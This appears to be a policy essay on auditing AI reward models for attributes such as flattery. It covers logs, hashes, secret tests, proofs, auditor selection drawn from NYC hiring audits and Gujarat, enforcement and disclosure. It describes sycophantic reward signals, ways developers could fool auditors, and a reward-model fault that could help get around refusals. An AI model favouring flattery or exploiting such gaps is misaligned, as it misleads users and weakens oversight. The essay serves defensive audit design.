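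A developer that edited the records later would probably be caught. If it had altered 1% of them, a random sample of 400 would include at least one altered record 98% of the time. The auditor can find missing records by counting, since 1,000 training steps with 512 answers each should leave 512,000 records. A developer could still write false records from the start, but without knowing which ones the auditor would pick.

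Storage would cost little, since a hundred million records of ten kilobytes each fill one terabyte. Privacy is a bigger problem because training prompts can include users' real conversations about their health or legal troubles. The law might let the developer withhold some of these, as long as the auditor treats them as missing data. Suppose the auditor draws 400 prompts, the developer withholds 80, and the flattering answer scores higher for 176 of the other 320, or 55%. Depending on the missing 80, the share for all 400 could be anywhere from 44% to 64%. The auditor should publish that range, and a developer that withholds too much will get an inconclusive result.

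### A different model from the one used

A developer could also give the auditor a cleaned-up copy of its reward model, or the wrong version by mistake. To prevent this, the law could require the developer to file a fingerprint of the model (a cryptographic hash) with the regulator before using the model in training. For an AI grader, the fingerprint has to cover the instructions and rubric too, since changing one line can change the scores. A rival could work out short items, such as the penalty strength, by hashing every plausible value and looking for a match. Adding a long secret random number to these items before hashing prevents this.

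A matching fingerprint proves that the auditor has the file the developer registered, but not that the developer trained with it. The auditor can check this by rescoring logged answers. If the log records a reward of 2.31 for an answer, the audited model should also return 2.31, apart from a tiny difference caused by the hardware. A few hundred matches would be strong evidence that the same model produced the logged rewards. The sample should include many answers with the listed attributes, because a copy altered only to stop favoring flattery might give all other answers the same scores as the original.

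Fingerprints and rescoring require very few resources, but the developer would have to keep every version of the reward model it used, and there may be several in one training run.

### Tests the developer has already seen

Cryptography alone can't stop a developer from training its reward model on matched pairs it has already seen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cryptographic certificate can hold on a known test set but fail on fresh data, and that six of nine published schemes are at least partly vulnerable. The paper's remedy is test data independent of both the model and its training data.

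The list of required attributes should be public, but the test pairs should stay secret. The auditor should also test some undisclosed attributes, including close relatives of the listed ones. If the list includes compliments to the user, the auditor could test praise for the question or exaggerated enthusiasm. It would be unfair to fine a developer for an attribute nobody had told it about, so the first time an auditor finds that an undisclosed attribute affects the reward, the law should only require the developer to explain the effect.

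Secret tests create a new opportunity for abuse, because an auditor could test 30 hidden attributes and report only the five that look best or worst. To rule this out, the auditor can write a test plan and file a cryptographic hash of it with the regulator before starting. Afterwards, the regulator can check the plan against the hash and confirm that the report includes every planned test.

Developers can also commission several audits and keep the most flattering one. If a single audit has a 30% chance of missing a fault, there is a 76% chance that at least one of four independent audits will miss it ($1 - 0.7^4$). Developers should therefore have to register each audit before it begins and file its result.

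Keeping the pairs secret also takes a lot of work. Once the auditor has run them on the developer's machines, the developer may have a copy, so the next audit needs new pairs. Language models can write these quickly, but people still have to check them. With 12 attributes, 100 pairs per attribute and two minutes per pair, each reader needs 40 hours.

The same problem affects the shorter audits that would follow minor changes to the training signals. Rerunning only the old pairs would reward developers for training on them, so the auditor should replace perhaps half. If the flattery effect has dropped from 0.15 to 0.02 on the old pairs but is still 0.14 on the new ones, the developer has probably trained on the old pairs.

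### A second reward that offsets the first

Even if the reward model doesn't have the preference, another training signal can reintroduce it, as user ratings may have done with GPT-4o. The auditor therefore has to score each matched pair with every signal and combine the scores as the developer did in training.

The auditor can also use the logs to help find a signal the developer didn't declare. If an answer's recorded total is 2.31 and the declared signals add up to 2.16, something else contributed 0.15. The auditor can then check whether the unexplained part tends to be larger for flattering answers. This won't catch a score the developer used only to filter training examples, because that score never enters the total. To find such a filter, the auditor would have to compare the examples the developer kept with the ones it threw away.

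Auditing the combined reward takes more work than auditing one model. The signals may run on separate systems, and their weights may change during training, so the auditor may have to repeat the test for several stages. DeepSeek, for example, used preference-based rewards only late in a round of training. The auditor also needs the program that calculates the total if the total isn't a sum, for example if the developer sets the whole reward to zero when an answer fails a safety check.

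The auditor should still report each signal separately, but any legal consequence should depend on the combined result. Otherwise a developer would fail the audit for its reward model's preference for long answers even if it had already added a penalty to correct it.

### How mature cryptographic proofs are

Even with fingerprints and logs, the auditor must still trust the machines that run the tests. A zero-knowledge proof could remove much of that need by letting the developer prove, without revealing the model, that the model with a certain fingerprint assigned a particular score to an answer. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proves a fairness score for a hidden model, but cautions that a proof based on one dataset may not hold for other inputs.

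Proofs for large language models have recently become affordable. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved the output of a model with 32 billion parameters for 4,096 tokens of text. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

An audit of 200 attributes with 400 pairs each has 160,000 answers to score. If each answer and its prompt totaled 512 tokens, and one proof could cover eight answers with their prompts, the audit would need 20,000 proofs, which would cost about $1,300 and take one processor three weeks. However, Sable doesn't hide the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a private model's weights.

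Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights. On a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token, it proves about 111 tokens per second on one processor. At that speed the same audit would take around nine days. But one fingerprint can serve only a limited number of batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit and fixes the weights at publication, before any proof begins. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a 400-billion-parameter model.

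Sable and FlashProve both prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary arithmetic on graphics processors isn't exactly repeatable. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. This difference could be a serious problem for an attribute audit, since rounding might change a reward more than flattery does. Both systems also prove generated text, so someone would have to adapt them to reward scores.

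Checking only part of each calculation is much faster than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), recording a fingerprint of a 7-billion-parameter model's calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, and opening one part of it for inspection took far less. A full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds. But a partial check provides weaker assurance, and it reveals the weights it inspects.

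Proving that a particular reward was used to train a particular model is much further from being practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested proofs of training on models with up to 13 billion parameters. On the largest model, the proof for a single 512-token challenge took 131 seconds, and 512 tokens is a tiny fraction of the text in a frontier training run.

Secure hardware is an alternative to proofs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read. The developer loads the encrypted model, the auditor loads the encrypted tests, and the hardware signs a statement linking the fingerprints of both to the result. This would suit a reward model audit well, because it hides the test pairs from the developer and the weights from the auditor.

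Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the secure environment and $0.12 on a graphics processor. They expect secure graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times. The auditor and the developer would both have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware.

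The law should require fingerprints and training logs from the start, because both require few resources and rely on long-established techniques. It could also let the regulator approve secure hardware or proofs in place of supervised tests on the developer's machines. Requiring secure hardware or proofs now would be premature, and neither would remove the need for the logs, which are still the only practical way to link a reward model to the training run.

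## Choosing and paying the auditor

Fingerprints and secret tests make it hard for a developer to deceive its auditor, but they don't help if the auditor would rather not find problems. An auditor who needs next year's contract has an incentive to be lenient with the company that awards it, and New York's law doesn't remove that incentive.

The final rule from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires an auditor capable of "objective and impartial judgment." It disqualifies anyone who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, or has a significant financial interest in either, "at any point during the bias audit." So a vendor's employee who had no involvement with the tool could resign just before the audit, conduct it, and return to the old job when the report is done. The rule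 contains nothing about the audit fee. The employer picks the auditor and agrees on the price, and nobody licenses auditors.

### What the auditors said

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved with the law, who disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for an audit, some did the calculations, some advised on fixing bias, and some certified that an audit had been done properly. Two would not call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice. A few early audits were done in-house, on the theory that another department of the employer counted as independent, but the rule on employment seems to forbid this.

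Some clients first asked whether an audit was worth the money. Two interviewees found that broader consulting paid better than audits, so an auditor who hopes to sell a client advice can lose much more than the audit fee by delivering bad news. US law bars auditors of public companies from selling those companies certain other services. Local Law 144 has no such ban, and not every interviewee wanted one. One said that working closely with clients on their data improved the audit, which is plausible.

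*Auditing Work* also reports from its interviews that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers sometimes kept data from the auditor. The city's guidance gave so little direction on sampling that, one auditor said, someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows with "stellar results." One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

### Two audits before the law

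Two vendors had commissioned audits of their hiring tools before New York required any. HireVue, which sells video interviews and candidate assessments, hired the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of algorithms. In January 2021 it announced that the audit had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit had looked at one use, a set of ready-made assessments for candidates early in their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that it didn't cover the facial analysis for which critics had attacked HireVue. (HireVue said at about the same time that it was dropping facial analysis.)

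The pymetrics study, which drew an open letter of protest over its funding and authorship, was narrow in a different way. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the company's source code, which gave them far more access than most of New York's auditors had. They confirmed that the software tested its models against the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics promised, but did not check whether the company's games identify people who will be good at the job. The paper disclosed its limits and its funding, but a job applicant who heard only that the product had passed a third-party audit would probably assume the audit covered more.

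In both cases the company had a say in what was examined and who examined it. A law that fixes the attributes and the measurements removes much of that influence, but the developer could still look for the auditor most likely to interpret the results favorably.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010.

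On paper, Gujarat's auditors were much better regulated than New York's, but the rules hadn't worked. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $510 at the time), while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or quit because they couldn't make money from accurate reports.

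The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineers from independent institutions repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits. The auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

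The repeat measurements, or back-checks, also showed that auditors hired by the plants under the old system had underreported pollution. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, these auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the reported readings were just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the true readings.

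Under the old system, 29% of reports across all pollutants wrongly showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more accurately when the plant wasn't paying them. This is strong evidence that the old system, rather than a lack of skill, caused the false reports.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants had reason to worry about an accurate report, since the regulator could and did cut off plants' water and electricity.

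The new system cost about $580 more per plant per year, including $180 for the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues put the value of the cleaner air and water at about $7,275 per plant, but they call both figures tentative. They tested the changes as a package, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the money, or the back-checks.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors, preset fees and rechecks in its revised scheme of January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national rules still need a pooled fund, so that the audited company doesn't pay its auditor directly.

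### What carries over to a handful of developers

Critics of Local Law 144, including Groves and colleagues, want standards and oversight for auditors. Gujarat had certification, rotation and penalties, and its auditors still reported what their clients wanted. Licensing is worth having, but it probably won't be enough if the developer can choose which licensed auditor to hire.

Duflo and colleagues expected their system to matter less for Gujarat's largest plants, whose auditors were mostly big nonprofit institutions with reputations to protect, but they had no data on those plants. A frontier AI developer audited by a respected research group resembles those plants more than it does a dye works buying a cheap certificate, so one shouldn't expect to find 29% of reports false, or to cut that share by 80%.

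Even in a very small market, random assignment prevents auditors from improving their chances of reappointment by being lenient. If six developers are randomly assigned among four licensed auditors, each auditor has a one-in-four chance of drawing the same developer the next year, whether it was strict or lenient. But a developer can still reward a lenient auditor in other ways, because the two will meet again and the developer may have jobs, research access or consulting work to offer.

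Back-checks should work better on reward models than on smokestacks. In Gujarat the second measurement typically came six days after the first, and a plant's emissions can change in that time. A reward model that the developer has kept and fingerprinted should give a second auditor almost exactly the same scores months later. If the first auditor reported a flattery effect of 0.02 and the second finds 0.15 using the same pairs, somebody has made a mistake or been dishonest.

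The regulator could also test auditors by planting flaws for them to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal for checking on a monitor by secretly altering what the monitor is supposed to detect, for example by slipping $20 into a cash register to see whether the cashier reports a surplus. They considered this impractical for pollution. In Gujarat it would have meant asking plants to pollute more. With reward models it costs little and does no harm. The regulator can train an open reward model to favor, say, answers that mention the user's employer, and see which applicants for a license find the flaw. Anthropic's experiment with planted flaws was a test of this kind, although its purpose was to study auditing methods, not to grade the auditors.

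### Four ways to appoint an auditor

| Who chooses | Who pays | What might bias the auditor | What the government has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Hope of being rehired | Catch lenient auditors |
| The regulator, from a licensed list | A fund that all covered developers pay into | Little reason to work hard for a fixed fee | License, assign and back-check |
| A public body does the audit | Taxpayers or the same fund | Political pressure | Recruit scarce experts |
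| An insurer | The developer, through its premium | Indifference to harms that never lead to a claim | Set minimum coverage and check that insurers can pay |

Most current proposals for frontier AI use the first model. The state would license private bodies, usually called independent verification organizations, which would compete for developers' business. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, describes a system in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and a market of expert firms checks whether AI systems achieve them. Supporters argue that officials know less about the technology than developers do and can't rewrite rules fast enough to keep up.

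Gabriel Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, opposes letting developers choose their auditors. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that competition among verifiers, which is meant to raise quality, will instead reward the most lenient. He cites the credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis competed for the business of the banks whose securities they rated. The usual answer is that the state can revoke a lenient verifier's license, but Weil argues that spotting leniency takes the same expertise the state was said to lack, and that a government with that expertise would have much less reason to outsource the work.

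The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, disputes this history and defends issuer-paid ratings as a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even during the crisis, higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. That is a fair point about ranking, but a rater can rank securities correctly and still rate them all too high. Similarly, an audit that correctly found one developer's reward model to be less biased than another's would be of little use if it wrongly cleared both.

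Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance. The insurer pays when the developer causes harm, so it loses money if it judges the risk badly, and it can hire whatever specialists it needs. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might hurt, so they want it tested properly. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never chose the product.

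Customer pressure could even make reward models worse, since users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the version of GPT-4o that flattered them. Insurance would help with some attributes. Families have sued OpenAI over conversations in which they say ChatGPT encouraged a relative's suicidal thoughts, and an insurer facing such claims would want to know how the reward model scores agreement with a distressed user. The insurer would care much less about whether it penalizes dialect, because users who rarely notice the penalty won't sue over it.

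Insurers also lack the data on past losses that they need to set prices, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which describes a wave of policy terms that exclude AI. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before they had any record of satellite losses. He concedes that no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, so these wouldn't affect the premium. That matters less here, because few attribute effects are catastrophic.

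A public auditor does not have to please a client. The case for using one is strongest when the material is sensitive, mistakes would be serious and there are only a few companies to examine. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, meet all three conditions. Governments already do some of this work, and the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. A public body can also hold classified information and has no commercial use for a developer's secrets.

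The case for government auditors is weaker for attribute audits. The material is commercially valuable but not usually dangerous to the public, and an administration could be tempted to influence how its own staff test for political slant. A private auditor chosen by lot is harder to pressure.

More public inspection doesn't always work, either. In a second part of the Gujarat experiment, retired officials of the regulator roughly doubled the number of government inspections at half the plants. They cited more violations, but the plants did not significantly reduce their pollution. Duflo and colleagues think this was because a cited violation was still several steps away from a costly penalty, so the result doesn't show that public auditors are ineffective in general.

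For reward models, the second option, assignment from a list, looks best. It also addresses much of the complaint about government expertise. Drawing names at random takes no technical knowledge, and Duflo and colleagues noted that Gujarat's regulator could do it in Microsoft Excel. Licensing and back-checks do require some expertise, but repeating another auditor's test is much easier than inventing it, so Weil's objection to policing verifiers has less force here than for judgments about whether a whole AI system is safe. The regulator could hire a university to do the back-checks, much as Gujarat used its engineering colleges.

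A developer can't wait months for an official to find it an auditor before each release. The regulator could assign one for two years at a time, so that the auditor already knows the company's systems when a new model is nearly ready. An auditor could grow too close to the company in two years, but would spend much of a shorter term learning its systems. The developer should be able to reject an auditor who has a conflict of interest, such as a recent job with a rival. It should get at most one rejection without a stated reason, because a company that could reject three of four candidates would in effect choose its own auditor.

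The fee has to cover the cost of the work, which the market price for audits in Gujarat did not. An auditor on a fixed fee keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so the regulator would need to recheck some audits and pay more for accurate ones. Paying for accuracy suits the fixed list of attributes, where a second auditor can repeat the test, but not the open-ended search, where two honest auditors may find different things.

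In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list insurers, regulators' funds, industry levies and large customers as possible alternative sources of payment, but recommend none because there is so little evidence on how each performs. They do want progress toward some alternative by the end of 2026. Their caution is reasonable for audits of a whole company's safety practices, which are broad and hard to repeat, but the evidence from Gujarat seems close enough to act on for a narrow, repeatable measurement.

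### Former colleagues and free computing

Having someone other than the developer pay the auditor isn't enough to make the auditor independent. The people who understand reward models best have often worked for a frontier developer, may hope to again, and may own shares in one. Those shares can be hard to sell while the company is private.

Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also say a lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the audited company and everyone else on the team should disclose any stake they hold. If a long waiting period would rule out too many people, a recent employee could do a specific technical job on the audit without leading it. For reward models, the law should keep New York's permanent ban on auditing a tool one helped to build and add a waiting period, which New York left out. A one-year wait in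 each direction would at least stop people from moving directly between developers and auditors.

Other fields also limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, all paying the same, would need at least seven of them to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. The limit matters much less if a common fund pays the auditor, because no single developer can then cut off the auditor's income.

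An auditor may also depend on a developer for access, which is harder to see than a payment. Outside evaluators today mostly work with developers' permission, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften what they publish for fear of losing access to the next model. A legal right of access solves this for the mandatory audit, but it doesn't help an auditor that also relies on the developer's goodwill for voluntary research. The law could make auditors disclose such arrangements and forbid developers to withdraw access in retaliation, though retaliation would be hard to prove.

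Computing credits raise the same issue. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but has used free access and credits from them. Credits can be worth a lot to a small organization, and a developer can stop renewing them without giving a reason. The tests run on the developer's machines anyway, so the law should require the developer to supply the computing, in an amount the regulator sets. Any other credits should count as income from that developer.

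Auditors with no financial interest in a company can still be compromised by becoming close to its staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies with access like that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two skeptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticize people who had become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, called the setup a recipe for "cultural capture." Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none. Auditors of reward models will need to question the engineers who built them, but they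 can do that in scheduled interviews without being based at the company.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) would accredit AI auditors on the model of the EU's notified bodies, the private organizations that certify products such as medical devices. It would also have each client deal with its auditor through a body similar to a corporate board's audit committee, which would keep the team that built the reward model from being the auditor's only contact.

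### Whether there are enough auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would make the shortage of auditors severe.

An attribute audit is a smaller job than that. Suppose eight developers each need four full audits a year, and each audit occupies five people for six weeks. That comes to 960 person-weeks a year, or about 20 people working full time. These figures are guesses, but even 60 people would be a modest number for a country to train. The team needs someone who has trained reward models, a good statistician, and readers who speak the dialects being tested. Only the first is especially hard to find. Firms that audit hiring tools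 could supply some of the statisticians, and a lead auditor could hire specialists for single tasks while staying responsible for the result.

Random assignment would still do little in the early years if only two or three auditors were qualified, and a conflict of interest could leave a developer with only one eligible auditor. The regulator might have to require audits of only the largest developers at first, and let a public body or a university do the audit where no private auditor is eligible. It should not lower the licensing standard to add auditors, since random assignment would then give some developers an auditor who can't do the work.

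## Publishing results and enforcing the duty

An accurate audit helps only if somebody acts on it, and Local Law 144 left that mainly to job applicants. *Null Compliance* describes the law's theory of change, meaning how it was supposed to reduce discrimination. Applicants would see a notice that the employer used a hiring tool, look up the audit, and apply elsewhere if the numbers were bad. Employers who lost good candidates this way would then want fairer tools.

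### Why applicants couldn't apply the pressure

The process usually failed at the first step, finding the documents. Even after an hour of training, the Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and they often found neither. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Ordinary applicants have no training, and many don't know that such audits exist.

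None of the 13 distinct audit reports explained enough for someone to decide whether to apply, and the law doesn't even require a report to explain that a lower ratio means a bigger disparity. The reports also had no figures for human reviewers, who might be more biased than the software.

An applicant who did understand a bad result had few options. The law gives applicants no right to sue, and employers don't have to offer another form of assessment unless some other law requires one. The only sure way to avoid the tool was not to apply, which hurts a person who needs work far more than it hurts the employer. If Black applicants stay away because of a poor ratio, the employer will probably hire even fewer Black people, and the ratio won't necessarily change, because it is calculated only from those who applied.

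Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account by one of the study's partners, concludes that disclosure laws can create a lot of work for consumers, who mostly won't do it, so businesses feel no pressure. Wright and colleagues think the law is more likely to work by making employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. That would require nothing of applicants, but employers would have to obey the law.

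### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for making employers comply with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a report on the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective," according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

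The department mostly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The post also reports that the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 line and that only three went to the right place. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one test caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which audits hiring tools under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their summary agrees with the law firm's on the main findings.

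Better call routing probably wouldn't have produced many more complaints. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit, but an applicant who never got a notice usually doesn't know the employer used a tool.

The department reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. It had also chosen the 32 companies from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits, so its review was unlikely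 to find employers that had never done one.

None of this is very surprising given *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025). Mayuga, who headed the department at the time, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She promised to continue an "education-first approach."

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify its complaint instructions, monitor the yearly audit requirement and consult the technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified,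 though it might look at some of them. These were arguably the most important recommendations, because a department that relies on complaints won't detect widespread non-compliance if few people complain.

Enforcement may now be changing. Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists his early cases, including a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment with over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency, but none under Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division by November, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens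 workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, so he may yet bring cases under Local Law 144.

### When silence is cheaper than compliance

An employer with poor audit results also had a legal reason not to publish them. US law can treat a hiring method as discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) sets out the three stages of such a case. The plaintiff shows that the method disadvantages a group, the employer defends it as a business necessity, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less harmful alternative would have worked equally well. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.7 has given the plaintiff much of the evidence for the first stage.

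An auditor who finds both bias in an employer's tool and an easy fix can strengthen a lawsuit against the employer. If software could reduce the bias at little cost without making the tool's predictions worse, a court might treat that fix as the alternative the employer should have adopted.

Federal agencies are retreating from this kind of claim, but some states are moving the other way. It has been a civil rights violation in Illinois since January 2026 for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

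Some invented figures illustrate the incentives. Suppose an employer that doesn't post its audit has a 2% chance of paying New York's maximum penalty of $547,500 a year, an expected cost of about $11,000. If posting the audit raises the chance of a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point, the expected cost of posting is $50,000. The city would have to penalize more than 9% of employers that don't post before posting became cheaper.

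Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. They couldn't establish why, and the employer may simply have stopped using the tool. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can prevent a plaintiff from obtaining the review. That's reasonable advice for a client, but it means the people best placed to find a faulty audit may be unable to tell anyone.

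### What a safe harbor would cost

A safe harbor protects a company from some legal consequence if it meets the law's conditions. A safe harbor could make it less risky to publish a bad audit result, and existing laws offer two different approaches.

Connecticut chose a weak version in its law SB5, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, but the employer can't know in advance how much the evidence will help.

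The U.S. Code's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* lets a lender test itself for discrimination, or authorize an independent third party to do it, and keep the results privileged if it corrects any possible violation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Comment for 1002.15* requires the lender to act when the results show that a violation is more likely than not. A test that finds no violation is also privileged. But the CFPB's regulation, *§ 1002.15*, covers only voluntary tests, so an audit the government requires would not get this privilege.

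A safe harbor takes evidence or the right to sue away from the people a system has harmed. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that liability for discriminatory effects gives AI developers the right incentive to test and fix their systems. If filing an audit brought full immunity, a developer could report a terrible result, change nothing, and be better protected from lawsuits than before. The families suing OpenAI over conversations about suicide, for example, might want to know whether a reward model favored agreeing with distressed users. A legislature shouldn't let developers withhold that evidence unless it gets something substantial in return.

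The law probably doesn't have to offer developers immunity in exchange for cooperation. New York employers could stay silent because nobody knew which of them were required to have an audit. If the law puts every covered developer on a public register, silence becomes an obvious violation, which reduces the need for immunity.

The more likely problem is that a developer will run only the required tests, because anything else its staff discover could be used against it in court. The lending rule suits this case well because required audits would remain available as evidence, while voluntary tests of other attributes would be privileged if the developer fixed what it found. Plaintiffs would lose access to some internal documents. The law would also have to stop a developer from running a required test early, calling it voluntary, and hiding the result.

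### Who would use the results

Users of AI systems are in an even weaker position than New York's job applicants. They choose ChatGPT or Claude for its price or abilities, not for its reward model, but they still get the effects of the developer's reward signals. Few users would know how to interpret a standardized flattery effect of 0.125, and some might welcome the flattery.

The law should require audit results to be published for people who can act on them, such as researchers, journalists, large customers and rival developers. These groups need different amounts of detail, and some details are risky to release. Three tiers of disclosure would cover most of these needs.

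Wright and colleagues and Consumer Reports both recommend collecting New York's audits in one place in a consistent format. A public database for reward models could have an entry for each released AI system, giving the effect of every listed attribute, its confidence interval, and whether the developer declared the effect in advance. The entry should also include results for each category of prompt. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found significant adverse impact in individual positions that disappeared in the combined figures, and existing guidance for Local Law 144 doesn't address this discrepancy.

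The summary would reveal few trade secrets, since it wouldn't need to include the developer's training settings, but misuse is a bigger concern. One open reward model favored refusing a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, but stopped doing so when the prompt's grammar changed. If a frontier developer's reward model had the same fault, publishing the exact wording of the prompt might show people how to get around the trained model's refusals. The summary could describe the fault but withhold the wording for 90 days while the developer fixes it. Without a deadline, a developer could keep the wording secret by never fixing the fault.

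**A full report to the regulator** would contain the test pairs, the settings, the failed checks and any disagreement between the auditor and the developer. It would expose the developer's secrets to hackers and careless officials, and the law would need to exempt it from public-records requests. The public would have to trust the regulator to read it properly. In audits that anyone could download, New York's department missed most of the potential violations the Comptroller found. If those audits had been confidential, Cornell and the ACLU could not have collected them, and it would have been harder to notice how little the department was finding.

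Approved researchers could read the full reports and run their own tests on the audited reward model, on the developer's machines. The regulator should vet the researchers, since a developer would be tempted to approve researchers friendly to it. Developers could ask the regulator to remove a trade secret from a draft paper, but they shouldn't be able to veto its conclusions.

Researchers would need legal protection too. Consumer Reports (2022) warns that fear of lawsuits significantly hinders people who investigate algorithms in good faith, and recommends targeted changes to the law. *Liability rules and standards*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that a safe harbor can protect independent researchers as well as AI companies. A safe harbor for researchers has a much smaller downside than immunity for developers, because it takes nothing away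 from people the system has harmed.

| Tier | Trade secrets | Misuse of known weaknesses | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
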